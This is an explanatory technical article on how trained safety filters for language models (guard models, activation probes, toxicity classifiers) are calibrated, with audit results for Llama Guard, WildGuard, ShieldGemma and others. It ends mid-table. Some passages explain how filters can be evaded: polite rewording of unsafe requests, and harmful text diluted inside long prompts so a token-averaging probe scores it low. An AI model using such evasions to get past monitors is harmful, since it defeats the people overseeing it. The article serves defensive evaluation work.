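# Calibration and consistency of trained classifiers that filter prompts or outputs for misuse

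## What a filter's score means and how calibration is measured

AI companies that offer a language model to the public usually add filters to it. A filter is a classifier, trained on labelled examples, that marks a prompt or a model's output as safe or unsafe. One filter may check the user's prompt before it reaches the language model, and another may check the answer before the user sees it. If a filter marks something unsafe, the service can refuse the request, withhold the answer or refer the case to a person.

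Before labeling content, a filter computes its unsafe probability, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the content is to be unsafe. The service compares this number with a threshold and acts on content that scores above it. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe items the filter flags, and the miss rate is the share of unsafe items it passes. Both rates describe errors in the labels, while calibration describes how well the probabilities agree with observed frequencies. If a filter is calibrated, about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are unsafe. A filter can label most items correctly even if its probabilities are well off, and a calibrated filter can still mislabel many items.

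### Three kinds of filter

The oldest design is the small text classifier, a neural network that outputs one raw number, called a logit, for each kind of harm. A sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, then maps each logit to a score between 0 and 1. Detoxify, an open classifier for toxic online comments, works this way. These classifiers take little compute to run, but developers built them mostly for text posted on websites, which differs from conversations with a language model.

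A guard model is a filter that developers build by fine-tuning a language model to give a safety verdict. It takes a set of instructions, often with a list of forbidden categories, followed by the conversation to judge. It outputs a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes followed by the category of harm. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, the Allen Institute's WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models ranging from 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters.

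Running a second language model over every message is expensive, and a probe avoids most of that cost. While a language model processes a prompt it produces internal vectors, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier trained on those vectors, which exist anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since put such probes into its public Gemini models. The simplest version is linear. With $x_j$ the activation vector for token $j$ of a prompt of $n$ tokens, and $w$ and $b$ learned in training, the unsafe probability is

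$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\right).$$

Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites an estimate closer to a millionth. The ratio depends on which language model is used for comparison.

### Reading a probability off a guard model

A text classifier and a probe both end in a sigmoid, so their scores need no further work. A guard model ends in a logit for every token in its vocabulary, tens of thousands of them, and somebody has to turn these into one number. The usual method, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out formally, keeps only the logits of the label tokens and applies a softmax to them:

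$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}).$$

Suppose the logit for "unsafe" is 4 and the logit for "safe" is 1. The difference is 3, and the unsafe probability is 0.953. If training had doubled both logits, the verdict would be the same, but the probability would be 0.998. The size of the logits therefore determines how extreme the score is, and it can change without affecting whether the verdict is correct.

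The method also discards the probability the model gives to tokens other than "safe" and "unsafe". If the model gives 3% to "unsafe", 1% to "safe" and 96% to unrelated tokens, the formula still returns 0.75. Softmax outputs add up to one whatever the model has learned, so a score between 0 and 1 isn't necessarily a meaningful probability.

There are other ways to get a score. In *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark of language models acting as content moderators, Hu (2026) used the token probabilities and also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, a guard model that estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then applies a sigmoid to the difference between the two log-likelihoods. That step assumes that safe and unsafe items are equally common. The measures below apply to all of these scores.

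### What services do with the score

A single threshold discards most of the information in the score. Kramár and colleagues use two. The service passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a slower, more careful language model to decide. In their tests, sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. A service can also send the middle band to human reviewers instead.

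OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a hosted filter that scores content from 0 to 1 in thirteen categories of harm, and it describes each score as the model's confidence that the content falls in the category. Liu and colleagues left such hosted services out of their study because the scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". In the guide's example, a frame from a war film receives 0.86 for violence, which the service flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. OpenAI recommends using the scores for logging, routing and review queues, and advises developers not to treat them as an automatic decision to block. It also warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration because it keeps replacing the underlying model.

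Calibration matters when someone reads a filter's score as a probability. Suppose 10,000 messages a day score around 0.3, and a manager staffs the review desk to find 3,000 unsafe ones. If only 5% of those messages are unsafe, the reviewers will find 500 and spend the rest of their time on harmless text. Calibration also matters when someone sets a threshold based on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, or compares the scores of two different filters. A service that only compares scores with a cutoff tuned on its own labelled traffic can use badly calibrated scores, because only their order affects the result.

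### The definition, and two numbers that are easy to confuse

Write $s(X)$ for the unsafe probability that a filter gives to an item $X$, and $Y = 1$ if the item really is unsafe. The filter is calibrated if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid s(X) = s) = s \quad \text{for every score } s.$$

Much of the literature uses a slightly different condition. It works with confidence, the probability that the filter gives to the label it chose. With two labels and a threshold of 0.5, confidence is $\max(s, 1-s)$ and never falls below 0.5. An item with an unsafe probability of 0.1 gets the label "safe" with confidence 0.9. The definition that Liu and colleagues use asks that predictions made with confidence $p$ be correct a fraction $p$ of the time:

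$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p.$$

Calibration of the unsafe probability implies calibration of the confidence, but not the other way round. Suppose a filter scores 100 items at 0.9, of which 80 are unsafe, and another 100 at 0.1, of which none are. All 200 predictions have confidence 0.9, and 180 of them, or 90%, are correct. The confidence is therefore perfectly calibrated, even though the unsafe probability is 0.1 too high in both groups. A calibration figure based on confidence doesn't show this error, which matters because a filter's two kinds of mistake have very different consequences. Readers should check which of the two quantities a reported calibration figure uses.

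### Expected calibration error

No finite test set has enough items at every exact score to check either definition directly, so researchers group items with similar scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the items into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the items:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

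Here $B_m$ is the set of items in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of items. Suppose a test set has 1,000 items. The filter labels 800 of them with a mean confidence of 0.97 and gets 85% right; it labels the other 200 with a mean confidence of 0.70 and gets 65% right. The gaps are 0.12 and 0.05, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.8 \times 0.12 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.106.$$

Papers often print this as 10.6%. Liu and colleagues treat anything above 10% as poor calibration, but that threshold is only a convention. Because the formula takes absolute values, the figure does not show whether a filter is overconfident or underconfident. This filter is overconfident in both bins.

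A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one bar or point per bin and a diagonal line for perfect calibration. A bar that ends below the diagonal means overconfidence. The example filter would have points at (0.97, 0.85) and (0.70, 0.65), both below the line. For a filter with two labels, the left half of the diagram is empty because confidence starts at 0.5. Plotting the observed share of unsafe items against the predicted probability that an item is unsafe uses the full width and shows whether the filter overstates or understates danger. Neither plot shows how many items each bin holds, so a large gap may be based on only a dozen items. Liu and colleagues therefore print a histogram of confidences with each diagram. For several guard models, most predictions have confidence between 90% and 100% and so fall in the rightmost bin.

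Errors inside a bin can cancel, which is a worse problem for ECE than the missing sign. For example, half the items in a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 might have confidence 0.92 and all be correct, while the other half have confidence 1.00 and are correct 92% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.96, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, although every score in it is wrong by 0.08. This matters for filters because so many of their predictions fall in that bin.

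Small samples, by contrast, inflate ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated filter places 20 test items in a bin at confidence 0.8. On average 16 will be correct, but by chance the observed accuracy will typically differ from 0.8 by about 0.07. ECE averages the absolute differences, so they don't cancel across bins, and a test set made up of bins like this will show an ECE near 0.07 even though the filter has no calibration error. With 2,000 items in the bin, the figure drops to 0.007. An ECE of 0.05 from a test set of 200 items is therefore weak evidence about the filter's calibration.

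Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, summarise the statistical literature by calling binned estimates of calibration error "biased and inconsistent". "Inconsistent" means that the estimate may not converge on the true value even with more data. More items reduce the noise, but as long as the bins stay fixed, errors in opposite directions within a bin still cancel out.

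Three steps partly address these problems. Evaluators can check whether the result changes when they use bins that each hold the same number of items (equal-mass bins) instead of bins of equal width. They can also pool several test sets, and resample the items many times to get a range. Hu did all three, pooling about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks. The worst-calibrated model had an ECE of 0.368 with equal-width bins and 0.367 with equal-mass bins, and resampling gave a range of 0.343 to 0.395. A difference between models that persists under these checks is probably real, but a difference between 0.12 and 0.14 on one small benchmark may not be.

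### Log loss and the Brier score

Two older measures need no bins. For an item with unsafe probability $s$ and true label $y$ (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), they are

$$\text{log loss} = -\bigl[y \ln s + (1-y)\ln(1-s)\bigr], \qquad \text{Brier score} = (s - y)^2,$$

averaged over the test set, with lower values better. (Berta and colleagues sum the squared error over both classes, which doubles the Brier score for a two-label filter. Published figures are comparable only when they follow the same convention.)

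Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, which means that a filter gets the lowest expected loss only by reporting the true probability. Suppose 80% of the items in a group are unsafe. Scoring them all at 0.80 gives an average log loss of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.160, while scoring them all at 0.99 gives 0.93 and 0.196. Log loss nearly doubles but the Brier score rises by less than a quarter, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A safe item has a log loss of 4.6 if scored 0.99 and 6.9 if scored 0.999. The Brier score can never exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit, so a few mislabelled test items can dominate its average.

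A drawback of strict propriety is that the two losses mix calibration with the ability to tell safe items from unsafe ones. The refinement error, which is the part of the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration, reflects that ability. Four hypothetical filters show how far the measures can disagree. Each handles 1,000 items, half of them unsafe. Filter A is the example from above, with every item at its group's mean confidence. Filter B gives the same labels as A but has confidences of 0.85 and 0.65, which match its accuracy in the two groups. Filter C outputs 0.5 for everything. Filter D outputs either 0.99 or 0.01 and is right 95% of the time in both cases.

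| Filter | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Errors at over 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 0.106 | 0.160 | 0.572 | 12% |
| B | 81% | 0 | 0.148 | 0.468 | 0% |
| C | 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0% |
| D | 95% | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.240 | 5% |

C has a perfect ECE but is useless. Most services would pick D, even though its ECE is worse than C's. The Brier score and log loss rank the filters correctly by usefulness, but alone they are poor evidence about calibration, because D scores better than B on both and is less well calibrated. Lek and colleagues, like many others, list the two losses among their calibration metrics. An ECE or a reliability diagram is also needed to show that a filter's probabilities have become better calibrated. Fully correcting A's scores turns it into B and lowers its Brier score by only 0.012. The rest of A's Brier score comes from the items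 it cannot tell apart.

### Confident errors, and ECE for each class

The last column of the table gives what Lek and colleagues call the overconfident error rate, the share of all test items that a filter gets wrong with confidence above 90%. They added it because ECE averages over the whole confidence range, while a deployed filter does most damage when it is confidently wrong, since those cases never fall in the confidence band that goes to review. A filter that has confidence 0.95 on every item and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of zero, even though 5% of its verdicts are confident errors.

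This measure is limited by its arbitrary cutoff, which excludes an error made at 89%. Filters A and B make the same 190 mistakes, but the rate is 12% for A and zero for B because B's scores are less extreme. The measure also combines misses and false alarms into a single rate.

Computing ECE separately for items that are truly unsafe and items that are truly safe addresses that last problem. In Hu's results, Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model instructed to moderate, flagged 85% of the benign items. Its ECE was 0.030 on harmful content and 0.730 on benign content, a difference that the pooled figure of 0.368 doesn't show. OLMo-2-7B erred in the opposite direction, missing 54% of harmful items, and its ECE was 0.310 on harmful content and 0.063 on benign content.

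These per-class figures are easy to over-read because even a perfectly calibrated filter does not score zero on them. If such a filter gives 100 items a score of 0.7, 70 of them are unsafe, and the filter flags all 100. It is right about every unsafe item, so the gap between its accuracy and its confidence on those items is 0.3. It is wrong about every safe item, so the gap there is 0.7. These gaps appear because sorting the flagged items by their true label also separates the filter's correct decisions from its mistakes. Per-class ECE is best taken as a sign of whether a filter's confident mistakes are mostly false alarms or misses. The false-alarm rate and the miss rate show much the same thing and are simpler to interpret.

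### Calibration, ranking, consistency and generalisation

Calibration is one of four properties that people tend to conflate when they call a filter reliable. A filter can have any one of them without the others.

The constant filter C is the extreme case of calibration with nothing else. If 2% of a service's traffic is unsafe, a filter that outputs 0.02 for every message is perfectly calibrated on that traffic and cannot catch anything. (It also stops being calibrated as soon as the share of unsafe messages changes.)

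C lacks ranking, the tendency of unsafe items to score higher than safe ones. A filter that gives every unsafe item 0.3 and every safe item 0.1 ranks perfectly, but it is badly calibrated and lets everything through at a threshold of 0.5. The results of Lek and colleagues on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, show a milder version of this problem. They measured ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages over all thresholds. They measured performance at the 0.5 threshold by the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsafe items caught. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranked better than LLaDA-Guard, 89.8 against 84.5, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for its scores, and there it did worse, 68.9 against 77.6.

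Review queues also depend on a second kind of ranking, in which the items a filter is least sure about are the ones it gets wrong. Hu tested this by removing the least confident half of the items, as if people had checked them, and measuring the error on the rest. The error fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B. OLMo had the lower ECE, so better average calibration did not make its confidence a better guide to which items needed review.

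A filter is consistent if it gives the same verdict when the same content is reworded. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give the example of a guard model that judged two refusals. It gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 (an unsafe probability of 0.02) and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41 (an unsafe probability of 0.59), so the two received opposite labels. The sentences may not mean exactly the same thing, since the second implies something about the request, but neither is harmful. Pinneri and Louizos call such a change a label flip, and the label flip rate is the share of items for which at least one rewording with the same meaning changes the verdict. A useless filter that answers "safe" to everything has a label flip rate of zero. One training method they tried reduced flips partly by pushing all scores towards "safe",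 which they describe as robustness "in a trivial sense".

A calibrated filter can still be inconsistent, scoring the same request differently depending on its wording. Suppose that 80% of the bluntly worded requests in a dataset are unsafe, and 20% of the politely worded ones are. A filter that looks only at tone, and outputs 0.8 for blunt requests and 0.2 for polite ones, is perfectly calibrated on that dataset and right 80% of the time. But a user can get an unsafe request past it by rewording the request politely.

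The same filter also fails to generalise to content from a source unlike its training data. On a second dataset where tone and harm are unrelated and half the requests are unsafe, only half of the items it scores at 0.8 are unsafe, and its accuracy falls to 50%. No measurement on the first dataset would have revealed this, because ECE, log loss, the Brier score and accuracy all depend on the test items as well as the filter.

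A change in prompt length alone can make a filter miss a harmful passage. In the linear probe above, the score is an average over tokens. Suppose a harmful passage of 50 tokens contributes +4 per token and ordinary text contributes −1, with $b = 0$. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5 and the unsafe probability is 0.82. If the same passage is in a document of 5,000 tokens, the average is −0.95 and the probability is 0.28, so the prompt passes. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and they designed new probes that use the highest-scoring token or stretch of text instead of the overall average. They left long prompts out of the training data because training on them takes far more computing power. They also chose their thresholds on data with a different mix from the test data, to avoid tuning them to the test.

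## How well calibrated existing filters are

Most published calibration figures concern open guard models, because anyone can download one and read its logits. Liu and colleagues carried out the first systematic audit, covering nine guards and twelve public benchmarks, and presented it in 2025 at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They concluded that the guards are badly calibrated and tend to be overconfident. Their results strongly support the first conclusion, but overconfidence doesn't describe all of the miscalibration. The Llama Guard models in particular seem overconfident in their "safe" verdicts and underconfident in their "unsafe" ones.

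### The audit of nine guard models

Six of the nine guards classify both prompts and responses: the first three versions of Meta's Llama Guard, NVIDIA's "defensive" and "permissive" Aegis guards, and WildGuard. The other three, which classify only responses, are the Shanghai AI Lab's MD-Judge and two classifiers from HarmBench, a project for testing attacks on language models. Seven of the benchmarks contain prompts, four contain responses, and the last pairs jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) with the responses they produced. Because the guards and benchmarks use different harm categories, Liu and colleagues reduced every label to safe or unsafe. They computed ECE with 15 bins.

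WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 11.4%. No guard averaged below the 10% that Liu and colleagues treat as the limit of acceptable calibration. ECE also varied widely between benchmarks. Llama Guard's was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark and 68.1% on HarmBench's prompts, while WildGuard's was 33.8% and 6.3%, respectively.

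Liu and colleagues judged six of the nine guards overconfident, based on reliability diagrams, which compare confidence with accuracy. The exceptions were MD-Judge and the two Aegis guards. Most of the confidences from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were above 90%, but this is weaker evidence of overconfidence, since a filter that is right 97% of the time should have confidence that high.

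### Benchmarks that contain only harmful items

Two of the seven prompt benchmarks have no safe items. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 handwritten harmful prompts, and the HarmBench set has 239 harmful prompts. ECE on such a set is the per-class ECE for unsafe items, which isn't zero even for a perfectly calibrated filter. Any filter score below 1 counts as an error, so a filter gets a low ECE by flagging everything with near certainty.

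Missed detections explain only part of the Llama Guard models' ECE on these sets. Llama Guard missed 13% of SimpleSafetyTests and had an ECE of 0.326. A missed item can add at most its own share of the test set to ECE, so the misses contribute at most 0.13. The rest must come from prompts that Llama Guard flagged correctly but with low confidence. It missed 49.8% of HarmBench's prompts and had an ECE of 0.681, which is only possible if the prompts it flagged had an average unsafe probability of 0.64 or less.

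Averaging over the five mixed benchmarks alone changes the comparison between guards:

| Guard | Prompts, all seven sets | Prompts, five mixed sets | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.227 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.207 | 0.232 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.192 | 0.240 |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.227 | 0.197 | 0.261 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.220 | 0.155 | 0.194 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.181 | 0.188 |
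| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 0.280 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 0.178 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 0.114 |

WildGuard ranked first because of the two datasets in which every example is harmful. Without them, Aegis Permissive does better than WildGuard, and the apparent improvement from one Llama Guard version to the next disappears. Every guard's average calibration error is still well over 0.10.

"Overconfident" is an incomplete description of Llama Guard 3, because in some confidence bins it must be right more often than its confidence implies. If a filter is overconfident in every bin, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which can't exceed its error rate. Llama Guard 3's ECE exceeds its error rate on all seven prompt benchmarks. On the WildGuardMix test prompts, for example, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 4.4%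 of the safe ones, for an overall error rate of 17.7%, but its ECE was 20.5%.

The miss and false-alarm rates suggest which bins these were. Llama Guard 3's "unsafe" verdicts on those prompts were right about 92% of the time, and its "safe" verdicts about 78%. Its unsafe probabilities are probably too low in general, which makes its confidence too high for "safe" verdicts and too low for "unsafe" ones. Liu and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the high miss rates, and in their correction experiments, a method that shifts the scores towards one label helped most guards on prompts.

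### Jailbreak prompts, and who wrote the response

The jailbreak set holds 602 prompts with their responses. The six guards that judge prompts had an average ECE of 0.51 on the prompts and 0.20 on the responses. WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% on the prompts but had an ECE of 0.349, which Liu and colleagues took as a warning that a guard can classify well and still have unreliable confidence.

That is a fair warning, but it matters whether WildGuard was overconfident or underconfident. If all of these prompts ask for something harmful, as one would expect of jailbreaks, then there can be no false alarms, and an F1 of 92.8% means that WildGuard caught about 87% of them. Its misses then account for at most 0.134 of the ECE. The rest must come from correct flags, whose average confidence was therefore at most 75%. WildGuard would then have been underconfident on strange-looking text, which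 is arguably reasonable. It's still a problem for a service that blocks only above 0.9, since many of these correctly flagged prompts would get through.

The comparison between prompts and responses has the same weakness. The responses are a mix of safe and unsafe because many attacks fail, so the 0.51 and the 0.20 come from sets with different shares of unsafe examples. Liu and colleagues conjecture that jailbreak prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the responses do. They ruled out prompt length as an explanation, since Llama Guard's ECE was 0.684 on the shortest group of prompts and 0.662 on the longest.

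ECE on responses also varied with the language model that wrote them. Liu and colleagues grouped the responses in the jailbreak set by model and kept ten groups. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 0.092 on responses from Qwen to 0.373 on those from Koala, and HarmBench-Mistral's from 0.030 on Qwen to 0.301 on Solar. Each group has only 33 to 69 responses. A perfectly calibrated filter that spread 60 responses evenly over the bins above 0.5 would show an ECE of about 0.12 by chance, so the small differences between groups could easily be due to chance, but the largest are probably real.

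Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on responses from a single model generalise worse. Llama Guard was trained on responses from Meta's internal Llama models and the Aegis guards on responses from Mistral, whereas WildGuard and the HarmBench classifiers were trained on responses from many models and had lower average ECE across the ten groups. The comparison is imperfect because HarmBench's developers had used this set as validation data when they fine-tuned their Llama classifier. Nearly every guard had an ECE close to zero on responses from GPT-4 and Claude 2, because those models refused the requests and a plain refusal is easy to classify. Some of the variation between response models therefore reflects how often the attacks worked.

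### Two probes of the cause

To look for a built-in lean towards one verdict, Liu and colleagues gave each of the six prompt guards a single space as the user's message, then the single word "unsafe". Neither asks for anything. The table gives the probability of "safe":

| Guard | A space | The word "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% |
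| Aegis Defensive | 29.4% | 9.5% |
| Aegis Permissive | 53.1% | 16.5% |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% |

Aegis Defensive leans towards "unsafe" even when the input contains nothing to judge. A single word without context was enough to reverse Llama Guard's verdict. WildGuard's and Llama Guard 2's scores barely changed, and Llama Guard 3 ended up favouring neither label, although Liu and colleagues interpret the results as a weakness of many guard models. The three guards that labelled the word unsafe with high confidence are related, since NVIDIA's names for the Aegis models identify them as versions of Llama Guard. Two unusual inputs can't show how much this bias distorts scores on ordinary prompts, but a bias that applied to every input would push all scores in one direction, a pattern that Llama Guard 3's errors suggest.

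In the other probe, Liu and colleagues tested whether a guard that should judge the response is judging the prompt instead. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every response with a space, which is harmless whatever the prompt. Llama Guard 3 gave these empty responses an average safe probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones, and the two earlier versions behaved similarly.

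A guard might handle a blank response badly only because it never saw one in training, so Lek and colleagues ran a more realistic test. They paired each of 250 real, safe responses once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised the share of "unsafe" verdicts by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 13 for Llama Guard 4. The share hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and judging responses.

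This leakage hurts calibration most, and does the most practical damage, when a user asks for something harmful and the language model properly refuses. A guard that reacts to the prompt will assign a high unsafe probability to the harmless refusal. A developer won't notice this fault if they test the guard only on data where harmful prompts usually have harmful responses.

### Dedicated guards in Safety-Flag

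Hu designed Safety-Flag, released in July 2026, to compare dedicated guards and general-purpose language models on the same items. It takes about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, and roughly half are harmful, which avoids the problem with all-harmful sets. The items include jailbreaks, subtle hate speech, offensive dialogue, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and descriptions of immoral acts. Hu had two other language models relabel a sample of 150 items, and both agreed closely with the original labels overall. Agreement was weakest on the Aegis items, where the two models agreed with each other more than with the original labels, so some apparent mistakes there may be labelling errors.

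Hu scored four guards on six of the benchmarks, leaving out the one on immoral acts because content-safety guards aren't meant to judge those. The last column below measures how well a guard's confidence separates its wrong verdicts from its right ones. It is the average error rate among the verdicts a service keeps as it drops the least confident ones first, from keeping all of them to keeping very few. Lower values are better.

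| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE | Error ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| Six general-purpose models, mean | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 |

All four guards were better calibrated than the average general-purpose model. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlaps with the benchmarks that share their names. Without the overlapping results, the guards' average ECE was 0.13, clearly below the general-purpose mean of 0.205. Much of the remaining gap comes from one very poorly calibrated general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-8B, without which the general-purpose mean falls to about 0.17. The largest general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-32B, had an ECE of about 0.14 on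 the same six benchmarks, lower than Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma. Training a model as a guard seems to help calibration, but not reliably enough to assume that any particular guard is better calibrated.

ShieldGemma's figures depend heavily on which types of harm it is tested on. Its policy covers four types, and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark that covers fourteen. When a benchmark labels content unsafe that a guard's policy allows, each confident "safe" verdict on that content adds to the guard's expected calibration error (ECE). A service that needs to catch only those four types could see an ECE much lower than 0.178.

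Low ECE also doesn't identify the cheapest guard to use. Hu weighs the two kinds of mistake with the formula

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of harmful traffic, $\lambda$ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and FA and Miss are the two error rates. Hu applied it to the general-purpose models, but it works for the guards too. With 1% harmful traffic and misses ten times as costly, Llama Guard 3 has a cost of 0.082 and WildGuard 0.141. At 5% harmful traffic the order reverses, with 0.218 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.179 for WildGuard. So in the first case the worse-calibrated guard is the better choice, assuming that the benchmark error rates carry over to real traffic.

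### How a model can miss half the harm and have the lowest ECE

Among the five general-purpose models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest pooled ECE, 0.127, even though it missed 54% of the harmful items. (Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.126, but Hu left it out of the ranking because it ran at mixed numerical precision.) OLMo classified about 90% of the benign items correctly, and its overall accuracy was 68%. Like the constant filter C, it had a low ECE because it was unsure. Its confidence averaged roughly 80%, which was lower than the other models' and so closer to its accuracy.

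Pooling the benchmarks also made OLMo look better calibrated. Its ECE was 0.127 on the pooled data but averaged 0.172 across the seven benchmarks measured separately, while the two figures were nearly the same for most of the other models. Pooling probably let errors in opposite directions on different benchmarks cancel out. On BeaverTails alone, OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items and had an ECE of 0.446.

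Llama-3.1-8B's ECE was much lower on harmful items (0.030) than on benign ones (0.730) because it flagged nearly everything with a confidence of about 0.9, whichever kind it was judging. That confidence roughly matched its accuracy on harmful items, 92% of which it flagged, but far exceeded its accuracy on benign ones, where only 15% of its verdicts were correct.

The format of the question partly determined how both models answered. Hu asked them to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo's false-alarm rate on the immoral-acts benchmark rose from 3% to 73% and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%, so it had largely been choosing (B) regardless of content. Llama's false-alarm rate on the harmless-but-alarming prompts fell from 97% to 33%. These error rates therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model. Dedicated guards answered in their own format,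 without option letters, so this bias doesn't affect them.

All six models look worse when measured by log loss. Always answering 0.5 on a balanced set gives a log loss of 0.693, whereas OLMo's was 0.730 and the others' ranged from 1.263 to 2.441. Most of the models classified far better than chance, but all six models' probabilities, taken at face value, were worse than no information because confident mistakes raised the log loss more than correct answers lowered it.

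### Temperature scaling and human review

Temperature scaling easily removes much of that overconfidence. It divides a model's logits by one fitted number, $T$, and a $T$ above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. Hu fitted $T$ on a random half of the items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. The last three columns give the full results of Hu's simulated human review: the error on all items, then on the most confident 80% and 50%.

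| Model | $T$ | ECE before | ECE after | Error, all items | Error, top 80% | Error, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
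| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

These corrections are large. Qwen2.5-7B's temperature of 8.1, for example, turns a confidence of 99.9% into 70%. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, and five of the six models ended up with a lower ECE than any of the four guards had without correction. Hu didn't report temperatures for the guards, so it's unclear how much correction would have helped them. The fitting and test halves also came from the same seven benchmarks, which is a much easier case than traffic from a new source.

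Temperature scaling doesn't change the verdicts or the order of the confidences. After scaling, Llama-3.1-8B still flags 85% of benign content, though its confidence is closer to its poor accuracy. Scaling also doesn't change the share of errors that reviewers can find by checking the least confident verdicts, because that depends only on the order. Suppose a service handles 1,000 items and can review the 200 least confident verdicts. With Qwen2.5-32B, those 200 include about 78 of its 136 errors, or 57%. With OLMo, they include about 90 of its 322 errors, or 28%, which is not much better than the 20% expected from a random selection.

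The models' stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 was better calibrated than their token probabilities, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.040 against 0.127 for OLMo. But the token probabilities were better at identifying errors for all six models. They are therefore the better choice for building a review queue if a service can read them, though they should be recalibrated if the service also needs accurate probabilities.

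### Newer guards and developers' own figures

Lek and colleagues measured the calibration of several newer guards while testing their own model, LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average ECE in the comparison, at 0.0875. One of their seven benchmarks, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts, which creates the same problem as an all-harmful set, so the second column of the table excludes it.

| Guard | ECE, seven sets | ECE, six mixed sets | Log loss, seven sets |
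|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.137 | 1.69 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 0.118 | 0.089 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.088 | 0.48 |

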